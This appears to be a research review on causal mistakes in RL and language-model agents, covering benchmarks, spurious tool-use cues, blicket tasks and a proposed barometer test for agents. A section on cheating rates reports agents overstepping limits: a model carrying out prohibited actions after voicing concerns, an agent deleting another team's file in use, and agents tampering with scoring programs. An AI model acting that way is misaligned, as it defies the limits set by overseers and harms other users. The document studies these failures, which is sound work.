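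*CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues, 2021) simulates a three-fingered robot that builds shapes from blocks. The experimenter can change almost any property, including the blocks' mass and size, the friction of the floor and the position of the goal. The robot's design is open, and a real one costs about $5,000 to build. Ahmed and colleagues trained 180 agents across three algorithms, four tasks, three training schedules and five seeds. None of the algorithms learned to stack two blocks. Most agents that trained with every property varying at random learned almost nothing, even after 100 million steps.

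Nobody can tell whether those failures were causal mistakes. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the agents may have needed more data, or that no single strategy works for every combination of properties when the agents can't observe the properties that varied. In the dog's world, we could settle the second possibility with a calculation on paper.

Ke, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, object that CausalWorld lets users change the properties of objects but not which variables affect which. Their environments show coloured shapes on a five-by-five grid. In the "chemistry" version, changing one block's colour can change the colours of others according to a causal diagram the experimenter chooses. They trained networks to predict what would happen next. In the block-pushing version, the best type of network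 scored over 90 with three objects but only about 50 with five.

Many networks that predicted well in the block-pushing environment did only slightly better than chance when an agent used them to reach a goal. Ke and colleagues say that one major limitation of their environments is that effects follow their causes immediately. The dog's problem, by contrast, depends on the delay between the press and the walk.

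*CausalGym*, from CausalAILab at Columbia University, is the most flexible of the three suites. It adds causal controls to existing grid worlds, Atari games, simulated robots and driving tasks. A user can watch a built-in policy act, replace its actions, or see what it was about to do and then decide whether to override it. The last option matches the casino problem, where the gambler's impulse carried information. CausalAILab was still updating the code in March 2026 but had not published a formal release. The experimenter has access to hidden causes such as wind, but nobody can work out the best policy by hand in the suite's larger games.

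### Do memory and scale remove the problem?

Sceptics can argue that toy failures come from withholding information that a sensible designer would provide, and that memory or more training would remove them. Some evidence supports this view. The dog's problem should disappear if it can see its last action, DQN eventually made progress on the masked Atari screens, and a few stray coins changed what agents learned in CoinRun. Very capable general models may also avoid some of these problems. Guo and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, succeeded in 99.6% of attempts at selected simulated robot tasks with prompting alone, though these tasks didn't test for causal mistakes.

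A more basic objection is that causal confusion is the wrong name for what happens to imitation learners. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work that attributed the problem to covariate shift, meaning that the learner drifts into situations the expert never encountered. The two explanations are compatible. De Haan and colleagues kept the demonstrations and the network the same and added one input, so that input must have caused the drop in reward, which it did by making the learner drift.

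Defenders reply, as Ashton did, that hidden variables and long-lasting effects are normal in real applications. Driving provides some evidence for this. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game, where a network given the car's recent path predicted the expert better but averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38 without it. The results varied a lot between runs, but a designer might reasonably include that input. The recent path is also a form of memory, so adding memory doesn't always fix the problem.

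The evidence that confounding persists at scale is weaker than some defenders of toy environments suggest. Li and colleagues conclude that "scaling on confounded data does not scale performance", but their experiments didn't vary the amount of data or the size of the network. Xing and colleagues' robot models are better evidence, because they were trained on a huge dataset and still followed the shortcut.

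However, nearly all of this large-scale evidence comes from learners that train on somebody else's behaviour, whereas the dog learns from its own actions and loses reward when it makes a mistake. The closest large-scale cases are CoinRun, where the mistake didn't reduce reward during training, and the news service, where changing the audience helped the learner predict. None of these experiments shows a large-scale learner that keeps manipulating a predictor and loses reward by doing so, so they don't settle whether the dog's mistake persists at scale.

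### What a transfer study would measure

A proper test would start with the dog's world and enlarge it one feature at a time, so that if an algorithm's behaviour changed, the experimenter would know which feature was responsible. The experimenter could first replace the two binary readings with images, then move the button farther from the door, then make the pressure last longer.

In a large enough environment, the best policy would be too hard to calculate, but the experimenter could still detect the mistake by comparing a working button with a dummy button that isn't connected to the barometer. Pressing would never beat waiting, so an agent should get as much reward with the working button as with the dummy. The dummy is a better control than no button, because any extra action can slow learning. The study would measure how often the trained agent presses each button and how much less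 reward it gets with the working one.

It should also repeat these measurements throughout training, since an agent may seem immune to confounding only because it hasn't yet learned to read the barometer from an image.

The researchers should write down their predictions from the toy results before running the larger versions. Guessing by coin toss would get both results right a quarter of the time with only two algorithms, but with ten it would get at least nine right only about 1% of the time. The ten could be variants of DQN and A2C that differ in return length, loss function and whether they see their last action. They should be chosen so that about half fail the toy test, because otherwise someone could score well by predicting that every algorithm fails.

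Predictions about remedies should be made separately from predictions about whether the failure occurs. For example, two-step returns may be enough to stop DQN from pressing the button when the door is one step away. If a pushed needle sticks and the door is ten steps away, the returns would have to cover at least eleven steps to include the press and the walk. If the required length grew with the distance in this way, the toy environment would have predicted how the remedy has to change as well as whether the failure occurs.

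## Do language-model agents make similar mistakes?

Unlike the dog, a language model has almost certainly been trained on text that includes the barometer example, so it can probably explain that pushing the needle does not bring sunshine. But developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models as agents, which call tools such as a web search over several steps and earn a reward for the final result. This training changes what the model does, and its new behavior may not match what it would say about causes.

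Language-model agents are less likely to make DQN's mistake. An agent can usually see its own earlier actions in its context, the text it reads before each step, so it would know that it had just pressed the button. Common training methods also credit an action with the actual outcome of the whole attempt, whereas DQN relied on its own estimate for the next step. A more likely mistake is the one in CoinRun, where the agent followed something that happened to accompany the reward, which didn't reduce its reward during training.

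### A cue that triggers needless searches

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a mistake of this kind. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, on 500 factual questions, where a web search helps, and 500 hard maths problems, where running Python code is more useful. The agent had both tools and received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. It attempted each question eight times, and training made the choices in its better attempts more likely. Each run lasted 30 steps of 64 questions, or about two passes through the data.

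In each run, the researchers attached a cue to every question of one type and left the other type alone. The cues for factual questions were a line naming a web index as the source, a tag reading "REFERENCE", and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. The causal diagram has the same shape as the barometer's:

cue ← type of question → need for a search

The cue is correlated with the need for a search in training, but an agent that has read the question learns nothing more from the cue.

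After training, Yang and colleagues gave the agent each maths question twice, once with the cue and once without. Only the cue differed, so any systematic difference in tool use was its effect. The table gives the increase in searches, in percentage points, on problems like those in training (DeepMath) and on simpler word problems from another collection (GSM8K):

| Cue on factual questions in training | DeepMath | GSM8K |
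|---|---|---|
| Web index line | +19.9 | +39.2 |
| Answer tags | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| "REFERENCE" tag | +7.7 | +20.1 |

In the most extreme case, the agent searched the web on 40.1% of word problems with the cue and 0.9% without it. The cues raised searches by at most 1.8 percentage points in the untrained model and in a model trained without them, so the cues alone don't explain this gap.

An unnecessary search doesn't always make the answer wrong, so an evaluation that checks only answers could miss the unnecessary searching. With the web index line, accuracy on the word problems fell by only 1.4 points. With the answer tags, it fell from 93.4% to 81.6%, but the increase in searches was much smaller. Something other than searching may therefore have caused most of that drop.

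This mistake differs slightly from the dog's because the agent can't set the cue. In these runs, the agent also never saw the cue on a maths question during training, so no reward could have corrected the mistake. The closest match among the small tests is the maze where the floor always indicated the side with the reward.

Yang and colleagues also trained agents that did see counterexamples. When 80% of the questions with answer tags were factual and the rest were maths, the tags still raised searches by 11.7 points on DeepMath and 8.4 on GSM8K. At 70%, the effect was zero on both. The counterexamples may have been weak because a needless search followed by a correct answer still earned the full reward. Counterexamples worked much better in CoinRun, where an agent got no reward if it missed a stray coin.

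### Why some cues worked and others didn't

Yang and colleagues also ran the experiment the other way round, attaching cues to the maths problems and checking for needless Python calls on factual questions. The cues (a header from a Python notebook, the opening line of a Python script and a tag reading "CODE") had little effect. The script line raised Python calls by 5.2 points on one set of questions, but it also raised them by 4.1 points in a model trained without it, so training with the cue explains little of the increase.

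The researchers suggest that a shortcut forms only for a tool the agent has learned to use well. During training, accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%. But the Python cues might also have been weaker cues, so Yang and colleagues swapped them. The ranges below cover three cues and two sets of test questions in each case:

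| | Cue suggests searching | Cue suggests Python |
|---|---|---|
| Attached to factual questions, which the agent learned | 7.7 to 39.2 points more searches | 0.0 to 3.5 points more searches |
| Attached to maths problems, where it made little progress | From 1.2 fewer to 2.2 more points of Python calls | From 0.3 fewer to 5.2 more points of Python calls |

The effect was large only when the agent had learned the task and the cue's wording suited the tool. Cues that suited the tool and cues that didn't accompanied factual questions equally often, so an agent that tracked only how often cues and questions occurred together would have learned both. This agent learned almost exclusively the cues that already sounded like searching. What the model knew from text didn't protect it from learning a spurious correlation, and probably helped it do so.

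The evidence about competence is weaker. Search was the only tool the agent learned to use well, so the results can't separate competence from some other difference between searching and running code. An agent that had mastered Python but not search would be a better test.

Yang and colleagues removed the effect by changing the reward. A second language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and the agent lost 0.5 for each unnecessary one, so two such calls cancelled the reward for a correct answer. The cue then raised searches by at most 0.3 points, and accuracy on the maths questions held up. But the published results for this reward cover only maths questions, on which the agent should hardly ever search, so an agent that never searched would look just as good. The method also needs a judge that can already identify which tools a question requires.

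These results come from one small model, with one training run per condition. A 39-point increase is unlikely to be due to variation between runs, but the sharp change between 80% and 70% could be.

### Putting the prisoner's dilemma to a language model

The prisoner's dilemma against oneself, which Krueger and colleagues used as a unit test, checks whether a learner trained only for immediate reward sacrifices some of it for later reward. The same question arises for language models because their initial training scores each prediction of the next word or word fragment separately. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) suggests that a model could fail by absorbing functional decision theory, which encourages agents to cooperate with others like themselves. The model might then make a worse prediction now so that future examples become easier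 to predict. This is speculation, and no experiment has shown it.

The easiest way to run the test would be to describe the game in a prompt and ask the model for its moves, but the result would be hard to interpret. The unit test evaluates a learning algorithm, whereas a prompted model has finished training, so the experimenter would have to explain in words that only the current reward counts. A model might cooperate because it misinterpreted this instruction, or because it was imitating people who cooperate in stories about prisoners. It might also recognise the test, since the original paper is probably in its training data. No published results appear to overcome these problems.

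*Steering behaviour testing for non myopia in language models* used another prompt-based test to look for signs that models steer their text away from offensive content to make later predictions easier. One commenter raised a similar objection, that the earlier part of the prompt could cause all the steering, even in a model that optimized only for the next prediction.

Training a model on the game itself, with reward only for the current step, would be closer to the original. The nearest published experiment is *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (August 2026), which used reinforcement learning to train Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in games against a copy of itself. After training, Kimi's responses were more favorable to causal decision theory, even in abstract discussion. This theory judges an action only by what it causes.

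That direction makes sense if each copy earned its own score, because neither copy's choice affects the other's and defecting always scores higher. However, the copies play at the same time, so the game doesn't test whether a model gives up reward now for reward later. The change in Kimi's stated views also doesn't show how Kimi would act in a different task.

### Language models as experimenters

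Other tests measure whether a model can find causes when that is its explicit task. Many use the blicket detector, a machine from child psychology that lights up when someone puts the right objects, called blickets, on it. One blicket is enough under a disjunctive rule, while a conjunctive rule requires at least two. Anyone who tests objects only one at a time will never see a conjunctive machine light up, and may wrongly conclude that none of them is a blicket.

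Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, adapted a version of the blicket task for children aged four to six so that learning algorithms could use it. Agents tried combinations of three objects and then took a quiz, gaining 1 for each blicket they identified and losing 1 for each mistake. Among agents trained with A2C and PPO, those with memory clearly did better, but none did well on rules held out of training. Kosoy and colleagues caution that the handful of possible rules may be too few to generalise from. Simple Q-learning with a full record of past observations mastered the training task in an average of 70 episodes, but its table of values doesn't help in situations it hasn't seen.

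They also tested two language models of the time, GPT-3 and PaLM, which read a description of all the evidence and did not choose any experiments themselves. GPT-3 found the true blickets in all four conditions but also named one to seven objects that weren't blickets. PaLM identified everything correctly when it had two worked examples that covered both rules, but did poorly when the examples left the rules unclear.

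Later studies let the models experiment. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) summarises work from 2025 in which language-model agents reliably inferred disjunctive rules but failed on conjunctive ones. Adults show a similar bias, while young children explore more evenly. Failing on conjunctive rules is a causal mistake about how causes combine, and an agent could make it without confusing a predictor with a cause.

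The blicket story is also no longer new to language models. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of reinforcement learning tasks for them, includes blicket puzzles with answers that a program can check, so a model that solves one may already have trained on hundreds of them.

Newer tests try to avoid this. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) renames the objects "nexioms", though this is only a partial disguise because the underlying puzzle is the same. It gives people and six language models, including GPT-5, the same machine to explore. Each model gets 24 trials with each type of rule. A supplementary experiment tests whether the benefit of exploring comes from planning interventions or from seeing the results of one's own.

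*Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026) goes further and gives actions and states neutral names in a fresh random order for each family of problems and each condition, so a repeated name reveals nothing. The experiment uses the same Qwen model that Yang and colleagues trained, but with its weights fixed. Asking the model to reason causally didn't solve the problem. Agents did better with a separate rule that stored a proposed cause in memory only if a controlled comparison supported it and unrelated interventions didn't point to the same effect. The same model proposed causes with and without the rule, so the improvement came from the rule.

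*CausaLab* (2026) is closer in design to the barometer. The agent first reads past measurements of crystals, which may contain misleading correlations. It can then change the properties of one crystal a limited number of times and see what happens, before predicting a hidden property of another. To succeed, it must give both the right prediction and a causal hypothesis that matches the hidden system.

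In all these tests, the model is told to look for causes. The agent in *Spurious Tool Use* and the dog had no such instruction. A model could do well on every blicket machine and still learn a bad habit when its training rewards something other than finding causes.

### Why a cheating rate measures something else

Reports of misbehaving AI agents mostly concern cheating. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts it as cheating when a model goes outside the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Some models do this knowingly. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions in cybersecurity tests but carried them out anyway.

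The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates ranging from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

We can learn little about causal error from these figures. An agent that raises its score by tampering with the scoring program is right about what determines its score, whereas a dog that presses the barometer's button is wrong about what determines its reward. An agent might or might not make the dog's mistake, however often it cheats.

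Some cases could be either deliberate or mistaken. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file another team was using. It may have known the file was in use and deleted it anyway, or it may have relied on some sign that usually marks a file as disposable. Both would count the same way in the cheating rate. To tell them apart, the experimenter could vary the sign independently of whether the file is in use, as Yang and colleagues did with cues and questions.

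### A barometer test for a language-model agent

Such a test should keep the dog's probabilities and rewards but change the story. The experimenter would replace the barometer, the weather and the coat with invented objects, and give them neutral names drawn at random for each training run. A familiar story would let the model recall the right answer, and a suggestive name could create a shortcut by itself, as the web index line seems to have done. Running the original barometer story alongside the invented one would show how much the model's knowledge from text helps.

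A third version should have a button that raises the pressure as well as the reading. A dog that pressed it whenever the reading was low would earn 5.26 on average, compared with 4.12 for waiting. A model that had only learned to avoid buttons would do badly in this version.

The agent should learn the rewards and probabilities from experience. If the prompt listed them, a capable model could solve the task with a short calculation, without any training. The experimenter would record how often the agent pressed the button before, during and after reinforcement learning, to test whether training creates the habit.

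Experiments should also vary whether the agent can see its last action. Deleting that action from its context would recreate the dog's problem, and this could happen in practice when software shortens a long-running agent's context. Even then, if training credits whole attempts, most agents would probably learn not to press the button, as the A2C dogs did. An agent that kept pressing it would be stronger evidence of a causal problem than DQN's behavior was.

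Finally, the experimenter should ask the trained agent, in a separate conversation, what would happen if somebody moved the needle, and compare the answer with its behaviour:

| | Answers that the needle has no effect | Answers that the needle brings good weather |
|---|---|---|
| Presses the button | A habit from training that conflicts with its stated belief | A mistaken belief that matches its behaviour |
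| Doesn't press it | Correct on both | Correct behaviour, possibly by luck |

Without the question, the two agents in the top row would look identical, though they might need different fixes. The answer is only partial evidence, because a model's explanation of its action may not describe what caused it. The experimenter should also have someone else move the needle while the agent watches, and check whether the agent still trusts the reading.
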